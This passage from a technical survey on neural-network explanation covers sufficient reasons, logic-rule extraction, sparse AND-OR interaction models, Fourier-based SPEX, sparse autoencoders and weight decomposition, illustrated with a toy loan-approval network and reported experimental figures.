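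One reply is that strict guarantees are valuable precisely when something unusual happens. For example, if an applicant forgets to tick the payslip box, the network will refuse the loan, and only the longer reason explains the refusal. Bassan and colleagues consider such guarantees particularly useful in safety-critical systems.

Another option is to exclude unrealistic inputs. A solver accepts any constraint that the user can write down, such as "payslip equals income", and the payslip then drops out of the reason. But nobody can write down a constraint that separates realistic photographs from all other arrangements of pixels. Limiting changes to ε, as VeriX does, is a rough substitute. It works for brightness but not for yes/no inputs, which have no small changes. It also excludes realistic changes that alter a few pixels a lot, such as a thicker pen stroke.

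The user can also accept a probable guarantee. Bassan and colleagues call S a probabilistic sufficient reason when

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S] ≥ 1 − δ,

with z drawn from a chosen distribution of inputs. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the network approves three-quarters of those with an income. Anyone willing to accept δ = 0.25 can therefore explain an approval by "income" alone. This is half as long as "income and savings", but it hides the applicants who have an income and nothing else. As with agreement scores, the probability depends on how common those applicants are.

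A still weaker kind, the baseline sufficient reason, only has to preserve the prediction when all the other features take one neutral value. An explanation of one kind may not qualify as another. On handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that 97.5% of the explanations from Anchors held up when an attack made small changes to the other pixels, but only 16% held up when those pixels were all set to zero.

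Finding the shortest reason is also hard under the weaker guarantees. Finding the shortest baseline reason is NP-complete, and the probabilistic version is believed to be harder still. For both, it is NP-hard even to find a reason whose length is within a factor slightly below n of the shortest, where n is the number of features. Naming all n features is already within a factor of n of any reason that names at least one, so in the worst case an efficient method can be guaranteed to do little better than naming every feature.

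### Networks trained to give reasons

All of these methods explain networks that already exist. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to give a short reason with each output, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs: its prediction, and a score for each input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network runs a second time on an input in which only those features keep their values, and the training procedure minimises

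prediction error + λ · (change in prediction on the second run) + ξ · (sum of the scores).

The middle term favours sufficient reasons, and the last favours short ones. Without the last term, the network could include every feature in its reason. Training includes partly replaced inputs, so such inputs are less unusual for this network than for an ordinary one. This is another reply to the objection about unrealistic inputs.

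On handwritten digits, the reasons contained 1.4% of the pixels, or about 11 of 784, and 99.3% of them held up when an attack made small changes to the other pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the reasons contained 0.5% of the pixels and 80.9% held up. For an ordinary ImageNet network, 88.9% of Anchors' explanations held up, but they contained 20.3% of the pixels and took about two minutes each, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for the trained network.

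These percentages measure how often attacks failed to change the output, which doesn't prove that no attack could. On ImageNet, attacks still changed the output for almost one reason in five. The network's accuracy also fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by 2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On text, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the reasons were longer. For film reviews, they contained 29% of the words when a neutral token replaced the other words, and 50% when random words replaced them.

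The shortest explanations also call for caution. When random values replaced the pixels outside the reason, the average reason for a digit contained only 0.65% of the image, about five pixels. The same network chooses these pixels and then classifies the digit from them, so it could learn a private code in which the choice of pixels identifies the digit. Such a reason would be sufficient for the network, but a person would learn very little from it about what the digit looks like.

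### Rules for a whole network

Explaining every decision separately produces many local reasons, and combining them all is feasible only for small networks. Another approach is to look from the start for rules that cover the whole network.

Extracting a decision tree is one of the oldest ways to do this for an existing network. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, grows a tree that imitates the network's outputs. Where the original data are sparse, TREPAN generates extra examples and uses the network to label them. The tree can test whether at least ten of twenty boxes are ticked, and that single test replaces the 184,756 rules mentioned earlier. The tree is only a surrogate for the network, so the user has to measure how often the two agree.

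Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, build a network from which it is easier to extract rules. Its inputs are concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing. For each class, the network adds up the absolute weights γⱼ that leave each concept j, and turns the totals into shares

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(γₖ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the largest totals dominate. Training then minimises the prediction error plus λ times the entropy of the shares. As entropy is low when a few concepts have most of the share, this pushes the network to rely on few concepts. The rule keeps only those whose share is at least half the largest one.

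To write the rule, a program lists the combinations of these concepts found in data where the network's answer is yes. It turns each combination into a condition, joins the conditions with "or" and simplifies the result. In practice, it adds the most common combinations first and stops when adding more doesn't make the rule more accurate.

Barbiero and colleagues tested this on four tasks, and compared the length of the rules with those from decision trees of limited depth.

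| Task | Accuracy of this network | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Rule agrees with this network | Terms in the rule | Terms in the tree's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recovery in intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| electoral democracy or not | 94.5% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| species of bird | 93.0% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 45.9 |

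The networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones, and three of the four sets of rules are very short. But the intensive care rule gives a different answer from its network for about one patient in five, which is a lot for an explanation of a medical prediction.

The 99.9% for birds may look better than it is, because if the 200 species are equally common, a rule that always outputs "not this species" is right 99.5% of the time. The rules' average F1 score of 95.2% against the true species is more convincing, since F1 depends on how many birds of a species a rule misses. The rules take as input attributes that another network has already recognised in the photograph, so they do not explain how that network recognised them.

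The rule for odd digits has 50 terms because it accounts for impossible inputs. The concepts are the ten digits, and each of the five odd ones gets a condition that mentions all ten, such as "it is a 1, and not a 0, and not a 2" and so on. An image shows only one digit, so "1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" would be enough.

Different training runs can also give different rules. Barbiero and colleagues trained on five different portions of each dataset and scored how often the same concepts reappeared in the rules. The score was 29% for the intensive care dataset and 36% for the bird dataset, but 100% for the dataset of odd and even digits.

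In *AIhub's TELL* (2025), the computer scientist Alessio Ragno objects that rules taken from a table of examples may not match the network exactly. For example, if nobody in the loan data has all three assets, the table contains approvals only for people with income and exactly one other asset. A rule built from it would refuse an applicant with all three, whom the loan network approves.

Ragno's alternative, the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer (TELL), lets readers take the rule directly from the weights. Each unit has yes/no inputs and only positive weights, and it outputs yes when the weights of its "yes" inputs add up to more than −b, where b is the unit's constant term. The rule therefore consists of every minimal set of inputs whose weights add up to more than −b.

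With weights 2, 1 and 1 and b = −2.5, the unit makes the same decisions as the loan network. Income alone gives 2, as do savings with a guarantor, and both fall short of the 2.5 needed for approval. Income with either savings or a guarantor gives 3, which is enough. The rule is therefore "(income and savings) or (income and guarantor)", which matches the sufficient reasons for approval found by deletion. Because the weights are positive, another "yes" can never undo an approval, so the search can stop extending a set once it is sufficient for approval.

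For a single layer with yes/no inputs, the rule agrees with the layer on every input by construction. This guarantee makes the layer less flexible, because a unit with only positive weights cannot count anything against an applicant. A lender who wants to penalise debt would have to add a separate input for "no debt". The rule can also be long. If a unit requires any ten of twenty inputs to be true, TELL needs a separate condition for every combination of ten. Ragno's article gives no figures for accuracy or rule length.

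## Sparse AND-OR models of a network's output

Most networks compute a number, such as a score or a probability, before making a yes/no decision. A logical rule describes only the decision, so it does not show how close a refused applicant came to approval. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has written more than 20 papers about a format that combines logic with numbers by writing the network's output for one input as a weighted sum of AND and OR terms. An AND term adds its weight to the sum when every feature in a given set is present, and an OR term does so when at least one is.

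The group claims that a few such terms reproduce a trained network's output, and that they are the basic patterns the network uses to produce it. The evidence that the terms reproduce the output is fairly good when there are few features. It doesn't establish that the network uses them, because the method relies only on outputs.

### Weights for sets of features

The AND weights come from game theory, where the economist John Harsanyi published the formula in 1963. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to neural networks. As in the Shapley formula, v(T) is the network's output when only the features in the set T keep their real values. The weight of the AND term for a set S, known as its Harsanyi interaction, is

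I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · [v(T) − v(∅)],

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, including S itself. In other words, I(S) is what remains of the change in output after one subtracts the weights of all the smaller sets inside S.

For the loan applicant who has all three assets, with "no" as the masked value, the weights are as follows.

| Set S | Output with only S present | Weights of smaller sets, added up | I(S) |
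|---|---|---|---|
| any single asset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| income, savings | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| savings, guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The −1 corrects for double counting, since an applicant with all three assets satisfies both of the pairs that lead to approval.

Ren and colleagues note that splitting each weight equally among the members of its set gives the Shapley values. Income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the other two assets get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. This splitting loses information, because the other two lenders have the same Shapley values but different AND weights. The lender who lends in proportion to a score has weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the single assets and 0 for every larger set. The lender who approves people with only income or with all three assets has weights of +1 for income, −1 for each pair that includes income,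 and +2 for all three.

The output v(T) equals v(∅) plus the weights of all the nonempty subsets of T, for each of the 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n features. The group calls this "universal matching". It holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because the formula turns 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ weights without losing information. A perfect match is therefore no evidence about how a network works. Finding that most of the weights are close to zero would be more informative.

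### Adding OR terms

AND terms are inefficient when features can substitute for one another. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky from any one of several blue patches. With ten patches, a single OR term describes this, but an exact description in AND terms needs all 1,023 non-empty sets of patches.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, therefore use both kinds of term:

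h(x′) = Σ a(S) · AND(S, x′) + Σ o(S) · OR(S, x′).

Here x′ is a masked version of the input x. AND(S, x′) is 1 if every feature in S is present in x′, OR(S, x′) is 1 if at least one is, and both are 0 otherwise. There are now about twice as many weights as outputs, so many different sets of weights fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

Σ |a(S)| + |o(S)|, subject to |h(x′) − v(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′.

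The tolerance ε is 2% of the average difference between the outputs for a complete input and a fully masked one. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called the lasso, because it tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

For the loan network, at least two models match all eight cases with the same total weight.

| Terms | Total weight |
|---|---|
| +1 for "income and savings", +1 for "income and guarantor", −1 for "all three" | 3 |
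| +1 for "income", +1 for "savings or guarantor", −1 for "any of the three" | 3 |

Under the second model, an applicant with only income gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one with income and savings gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. No exact AND-OR model of this network has a total below 3, so the penalty does not favor either of the two models.

The first model resembles network A from earlier, which has a detector for each pair, and the second resembles network B, which has a "savings or guarantor" unit. But the optimisation uses only outputs, which are the same for A and B, so it cannot distinguish them. The penalty also does not guarantee the fewest terms, because a blend of the two models, with six terms of weight ±1/2, has the same total weight of 3.

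### How few terms trained networks need

Zhang and colleagues computed AND-OR models for three kinds of network.

| Networks | Inputs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| image networks (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet) | 1,000 photographs | the 10 most active blocks in an early layer |
| language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4) | 100 sentences | 10 words or phrases that the researchers picked by hand |
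| PointNet, which classifies objects from points in three dimensions | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts, such as the seat and the front wheel |

With ten features there are 2,048 possible weights, and with nine there are 1,024. A term is salient if its weight exceeds the tolerance, and the average number of salient terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks. The 100 largest terms and a constant reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input with an average R² of 0.997. Larger models did not need noticeably more terms than smaller ones.

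The 100-term model compresses the network's outputs. Naming one of 2,048 terms takes 11 bits, so with 8-bit weights, 100 terms take 1,900 bits. Listing all 1,024 outputs at 8 bits each would take 8,192 bits. A table of random numbers would not compress like this. Still, a hundred terms is a lot to read about how ten phrases affect one number. A ten-term model is much easier to follow, but the R² of 0.997 is for the 100-term model.

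It would help to know how much of the sparsity comes from training. Networks with random weights would give a baseline, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends them as a routine control.

### Terms that recur in other inputs and networks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same terms recur across inputs, which we would not expect if the terms merely happened to fit one input. They used 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, with nine facial features such as the nose and the left eye. The 100 most common terms covered 83.0% of the salient terms in an average photograph. For the motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%.

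These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. With nine features, only 81 different terms involve one or two features (9 single features, 36 AND pairs and 36 OR pairs), so a list of 100 terms could include them all. If most of the salient terms are this small, the list could cover most of them even if each photograph used different pairs.

The terms also recur across language models. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared pairs of open models on the same prompts. They counted a term as shared if it appeared in both models and its weight had the same sign. Shared terms tended to involve few words and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. Terms found in only one model involved more words, and their positive and negative weights mostly cancelled out. More advanced models shared more terms, which Lou and colleagues take as a sign that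 such models may be converging on common patterns.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the terms may be more fundamental than individual neurons, because the terms transfer from one model to another and neurons do not. But two models that respond similarly to the same masked prompts can have similar terms whatever happens inside them. When they compared language models, they also used only predictions on which both models favoured the same next word. Their results are good evidence that the models behave alike, but little evidence of whether they use the same mechanism.

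To test generalisation, Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of a collection of small photographs and checked which terms from one also appeared in the other. By weight, over 70% of the single-feature terms recurred, but only about 33% of the six-feature terms did. Overall, 42.7% of the positive weight and 31.6% of the negative weight recurred. Part of the difference between small and large terms could be chance, since ten features form only ten sets of one but 210 sets of six.

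The changes during training are more persuasive. The larger terms first weakened, then grew again as the network began to overfit, that is, to learn peculiarities of its training examples. This suggests that an AND-OR model could help an engineer detect overfitting. It also means that a faithful list of terms includes many that reflect accidents of training, because the network depends on them.

### Why so few terms might be enough

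Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the sparsity. Let v̄(k) be the network's average output over all masked versions of an input in which exactly k features are present. Their argument covers inputs that meet two criteria. Monotonicity requires v̄(k) to rise with k, so that on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input. Smoothness requires the rise to be fairly steady:

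|v̄(k + 2) − 2v̄(k + 1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n,

where C is a constant. For the loan applicant with all three assets, the averages are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1. They are smooth with C = 2, but narrowly fail the strict version of monotonicity because the first step is flat.

The number of salient terms is then at most

U = M/(ηε).

If N terms have weights above ε, their total weight is more than Nε, so N is less than the total weight divided by ε. Bounding N therefore requires a limit on the total weight. The averages v̄(k) depend only on the net weight of all terms of each kind and size, after positive and negative weights cancel. M is the smallest sum of the absolute values of these net weights that fits the averages within the tolerance. η is the share of the total weight that remains after cancellation, so dividing M by η is meant to restore the cancelled weight.

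The two criteria restrict M but not η. Suppose a network adds 1 for each of five features and subtracts 1 for each of five others. Its average output is 0 for every k, although ten terms have substantial weights. More complex cancellation could hide far more terms.

Zhang and colleagues measure η rather than derive it, and find that it averages 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. It is above 0.1 for about 97% of inputs to the language models and 87% of inputs to the image networks. These values are large enough for the bound to be useful, but measuring η requires the weights, and anyone who has the weights can count the large ones directly. The argument therefore connects sparsity with limited cancellation, but is not enough on its own to predict that a new network will be sparse.

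An earlier proof by Ren and colleagues has the same gap. It assumes that no term involves more than a certain number of features, that average confidence rises as more features appear (monotonicity), and that confidence does not collapse when some are missing. For three language models, the bound averaged 184 to 293 terms, while the actual number averaged 29 to 51. Monotonicity held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The others needed more terms, but only 43 to 80 on average, so sparsity does not require monotonicity.

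Some functions are not sparse in this format. One example from Ren and colleagues is parity, where the output is 1 if the number of features present is odd and 0 if it is even. The AND weight of a set with k features is then (−2)^(k−1), so no weight is zero, and the weight for ten features is −512. Ren and colleagues reply that parity is not a typical classification task, which is fair for networks that classify photographs but less obviously so for networks that do arithmetic or check code.

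Sparsity also depends on what is masked. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Harsanyi's formula to the blocks of image networks instead of the inputs. Each block adds a correction to the values it receives, so masking a block means removing its correction and passing the values on unchanged. A network with eight blocks has 255 non-empty sets of blocks. Sets of five had the largest total squared weight, and sets of up to three contributed only about 14%. Keeping the largest 128 terms preserved 99.7% of the total squared weight but changed about one prediction in eight, which shows that the largest terms can hold nearly all the weight without reproducing the network's decisions. This does not contradict the results on input features, and Yan and colleagues did not use OR terms or the sparsity penalty.

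### What the match leaves out

The "universal" match covers only masked versions of one input, so we cannot infer from it what the network would do if a word were replaced with another or if an applicant's income rose.

It also covers only the chosen features. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer into 25 blocks, choose ten to mask in different combinations, and leave the other 15 visible throughout. The terms therefore describe what those ten blocks add when the other 15 are already visible. For sentences, they select phrases that are meaningful to people, which makes it less surprising that the resulting terms look meaningful too.

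An AND-OR model depends on the masked value as much as Shapley values depend on the baseline. For the loan applicant with only income, every weight is 0 if the masked value is "no". If it is "yes", the model has a single AND term, "no savings and no guarantor", with weight −1. This is a better explanation than the Shapley values of −1/2 each, because it shows that the applicant needs to fix only one of the two.

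Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent a network's patterns. They describe their method as projecting the network's logic onto these terms, and say the result is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes. This description is sensible but hard to reconcile with their claim that the terms are "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN". The loan network has two equally concise projections, and neither contains the weighted sum that the network computes.

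The number of times the network must be run grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features require 1,024 runs, 20 require about a million, and 25 require about 34 million. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this growth in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, but point to approximations that reduce the computation. Their paper studies how terms change when developers train a language model further on examples of a specific task. It finds that the early steps, roughly the first 1,000, mostly remove terms that look like noise, and that later steps mostly add new ones. These terms involve many words, cancel one another and seldom appear in other models.

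The formula itself could create some of these terms. Ren and colleagues show that if independent random noise affects each output, the variance of the noise in I(S) grows in proportion to 2^|S|, so a term with ten features is far noisier than a term with one. The tolerance ε is meant to absorb small errors but may not absorb them all.

### Searching among hundreds of features

A film review can easily have 300 words, and nobody can run a network on 2³⁰⁰ masked versions of it. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a search that works with up to about 1,000 features. They object that AND terms amplify small variations in the output, which limits their practical use. They begin with Fourier terms instead:

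v(T) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(S).

Each Fourier term belongs to a set S of features, as an AND term does, but it adds F(S) to the output when an even number of those features are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. The terms are orthogonal, which roughly means they do not overlap, so small noise in the outputs changes the weights only slightly.

Whether a network is sparse depends on the choice of terms. The loan network needs only three AND terms, but all eight of its Fourier weights are non-zero: 3/8 for the empty set, −3/8 for income, and 1/8 or −1/8 for each of the other six. Parity has only two non-zero Fourier weights, but all its AND weights are non-zero except the one for the empty set.

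SPEX chooses its masks so that the outputs give sums of many Fourier weights. If just one weight in a sum is large, planned changes to the masks flip the sum's sign in a pattern that identifies that weight's set. The same mathematics lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the network.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails". SPEX instead finds that the two words have a joint effect. In a question-answering test with 128 sentences from encyclopedia articles, the set of three sentences that SPEX ranked as most important was the same three that people had marked as necessary to answer the question. Across three datasets, SPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature methods did.

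Users who prefer AND terms can calculate them from the Fourier weights:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over every T that contains S.

For "income and savings", this gives 4 · (1/8 + 1/8) = 1, as before. The conversion can bring back some of the noise, because for a set of five features it multiplies an error in a Fourier weight by 32. SPEX limits this noise by keeping only a few Fourier weights and setting the rest to zero.

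In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They observe that when a large set of features has an important Fourier weight, the sets formed by leaving out one feature usually do too. In 20 examples from two tasks, this held for more than 80% of such smaller sets on average. ProxySPEX runs the network on random masks and fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Such trees are good at learning effects that build up in this way. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier weights exactly.

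The two methods provide independent evidence that a fairly small number of joint effects can approximate a large model's response to masking, even with hundreds of features. Both methods depend on assumptions about those effects. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if there are many important sets of features. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees perform worse when a large set is important but the smaller sets within it are not.

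On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX needed about 200 Fourier terms to be as faithful as its full list of terms. That is fewer than one score per word, but each term can involve several words, and its sign depends on whether an odd or even number of them are present. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to interpret than single-feature scores, and that better ways to display them are needed.

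## Short descriptions of the network's internal mechanisms

Researchers have to examine a network's internal values and weights, not just its outputs, to tell whether it works like network A, which detects "income and savings" and "income and guarantor", or like network B, which detects "savings or guarantor". But units in a trained network rarely have functions as easy to name as these.

### Why single units are hard to describe

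Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the neurons of language models respond in unpredictable patterns that don't correspond to human concepts. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as its own pattern across several neurons.

Suppose a network has to pass all three facts about a loan applicant through two units. It could use these patterns.

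| Fact | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 0 |
| savings | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| guarantor | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network adds up the rows for the facts that are true, so an applicant with income and savings produces the values 0.5 and 0.87. To check for a fact, a later layer multiplies these values by that fact's row and adds the products. A positive total means that the fact is true. For this applicant, the totals are about 0.5 for income, 0.5 for savings and −1 for the guarantor. Superposition works only when few features are present at once. An applicant with all three assets produces 0 and 0, the same values as an applicant with none.

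The first unit responds to all three facts, so no short label describes it. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

### Describing internal values with few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns the internal values x into a longer list of feature strengths zᵢ, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds x from a dictionary that contains one direction dᵢ for each feature:

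x̂ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|. In the example, the ideal dictionary is the three rows of the table, and the applicant with income and savings becomes the list (1, 1, 0). A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from its input, also through a list of features that are mostly zero. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

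The larger the dictionary, the fewer features are needed at a time. A researcher who only minimises the number of active features therefore ends up with an enormous dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used the two-part code to choose between autoencoders instead. If L of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, describing the internal values for one token takes at most about

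L · (B + log₂ D) bits.

An existing autoencoder on the language model GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. Sending these features takes 1,405 bits, with 7 bits for each feature's strength, while sending GPT-2's 768 internal values directly takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variance in those values.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. Identifying the entry takes 1,999 bits and specifying its strength takes 7, so their formula gives 2,006 bits. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. The existing autoencoder still gives a shorter description, but by much less than they report.

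These figures exclude the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder must encode about 39,000 tokens before it saves as many bits as the dictionary takes to store. That is very little text for a computer, but a person would still need to learn what the 25,000 features mean.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained what looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes and could appear in several digits.

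Minimising description length can also discourage feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose two features A and B each appear in 10% of cases, independently. An autoencoder could list them separately or use three features: "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option always has fewer active features on average, here 0.19 instead of 0.20. But if each feature has its own code, the three features take 0.954 bits per case and the original two take 0.938, so the description is shorter without splitting. If A and B appear together in 9% of cases and alone in 1% each, the original two still take 0.938 bits but the three features take only 0.598, so the description is shorter with "both" in the dictionary.

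Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", because a short code alone would not make the features readable. This means that a reader can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations. Otherwise the reader might have to study every pair of features, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. The requirement still allows features to form a hierarchy. If "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, the code needs to specify "bird" only for texts about animals. If animals appear in 10% of cases and birds in a fifth of those, this halves the average code length for "bird", from 0.14 bits per case to 0.07.

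Ayonrinde and Jaburi kept this measure in 2025, measuring the conciseness of an autoencoder's explanation by the number of bits needed for its features. But feature splitting remained common in practice. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features per dictionary on the same model. For per-layer transcoders, 57% of features in the smaller dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one.

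Bushnaq and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a transcoder replaces part of the network with a different kind of function, which can reproduce a layer's outputs by steps the layer doesn't take. They therefore decompose the network's weights.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder Δ:

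W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each product u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how strongly the input points in the direction v_c and outputs a vector in the direction u_c, scaled by that amount. A matrix can be split into more of these products than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition.

The parts should meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How training encourages it |
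|---|---|---|
| parameter faithfulness | the parts add up to the original weights | Δ fills any gap, and a penalty keeps Δ small |
| minimality | few parts matter for any one input | a penalty on the parts' importance |
| mechanistic faithfulness | removing the other parts, in any combination, leaves the output the same | a penalty on changes in output after random and adversarial removals |
| simplicity | each part does as little as possible | rank one, and an extra penalty on parts that matter often |

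A separate network estimates the importance g of every part for every token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays, while a part with importance 0 can stay, disappear or shrink. The output should be nearly the same for every choice of r.

In the loan network, the natural parts are the three terms of the sum: 2·income, savings and guarantor. For an applicant with all three assets, the income and savings parts are enough for approval, because they bring the sum to 3 and adding any fraction of the guarantor part cannot undo the approval. This is the same idea as a sufficient reason, applied to parts of the network instead of input values.

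The words "in any combination" rule out some bad decompositions. Suppose someone adds two more parts to the loan network, +5·income and −5·income. They cancel, so the parts still add up to the original weights, and removing both changes nothing. But removing only the positive part lowers the sum for the applicant with all three assets from 4 to −1, and the network refuses the loan.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a decomposition with a separate part for every input. Each part gives the right output for its own input and counts as important only there. One more part makes them all sum to the original weights. This lookup table reproduces every output on the training data using one part at a time, but it doesn't explain how the network works. It fails as soon as the parts counted as unimportant can be added back.

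There are too many combinations of removals to test them all, and a random sample can easily miss the most damaging ones. Training therefore also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that change the output most. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, it did much worse on removals chosen to cause damage.

However, an adversary with no limits would reject even reasonable decompositions. Suppose 100 unused mechanisms each randomly add 0.01 to some value or subtract 0.01 from it. Together they typically shift the value by about 0.1, but an adversary that removes only the ones that subtract can shift it by about 0.5. In their main evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting noise in one text. They don't have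 a satisfactory answer to how much robustness to demand.

The simplicity penalty discourages parts from doing two unrelated jobs. If a part matters for s tokens in a batch, its penalty is roughly s·log₂(1 + s). The penalty is about 4,484 for one part that matters for 500 tokens, but about 3,986 in total for two parts that matter for 250 each, so training favours splitting the jobs. The logarithm comes from a description-length argument, in which a part that matters more often has to be specified more precisely to keep the total error the same.

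Bushnaq and colleagues can also group parts from different matrices by minimising

Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α·rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i matters and rᵢ is how many parts it contains. The logarithm is the cost of naming the group, and α sets the cost of reading its contents. Grouping parts that nearly always work together saves names, but grouping parts that seldom do makes the reader study irrelevant ones. They did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found most single parts interpretable.

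### Results on a small language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a general collection of text. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token.

The whole decomposition may be no shorter than the weights. Each part takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 parts take 15 to 38 million, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. A description of the network's computation on a single token is much shorter, because it uses 205 parts, which take only 1–3% as many numbers as the weights.

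This shorter description loses some accuracy. The original model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the parts but without Δ. With only the parts that matter for each token, it is 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

The requirement that any combination of the other parts can be removed is met only loosely. The divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are essential.

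For a given number of active parts, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, under three ways of counting those parts. Transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output, whereas the decomposition is trained on the model's final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the decomposition no longer had an advantage. The table shows how much the loss rose when they replaced all four feedforward layers (which process each token separately), using as inputs either the original model's values or values that included errors from earlier replacements.

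| Method | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| per-layer transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders performed better under the conditions they were trained for and far worse under others. This suggests that they had partly learned to compensate for one another instead of imitating the layers. For understanding how the network works, a decomposition that stays stable across conditions matters more than one with the lowest loss in a single setting.

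The decomposition also avoided feature splitting. The number of parts in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above) as the number available rose from half to four times the original. An AI judge found the parts about as coherent as ordinary transcoders' features, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

Parts can also span several components of the network's architecture, such as attention heads. Each head in an attention layer moves information between tokens, and researchers usually study heads one at a time. In this model, one pair of parts made several heads focus on the preceding tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most other such parts had little effect.

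#### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 parts behind this prediction when they used the adversary. Two pathways contributed most. One carries information about the princess's gender to the next word, and the other makes a pronoun more likely after the verb "lost".

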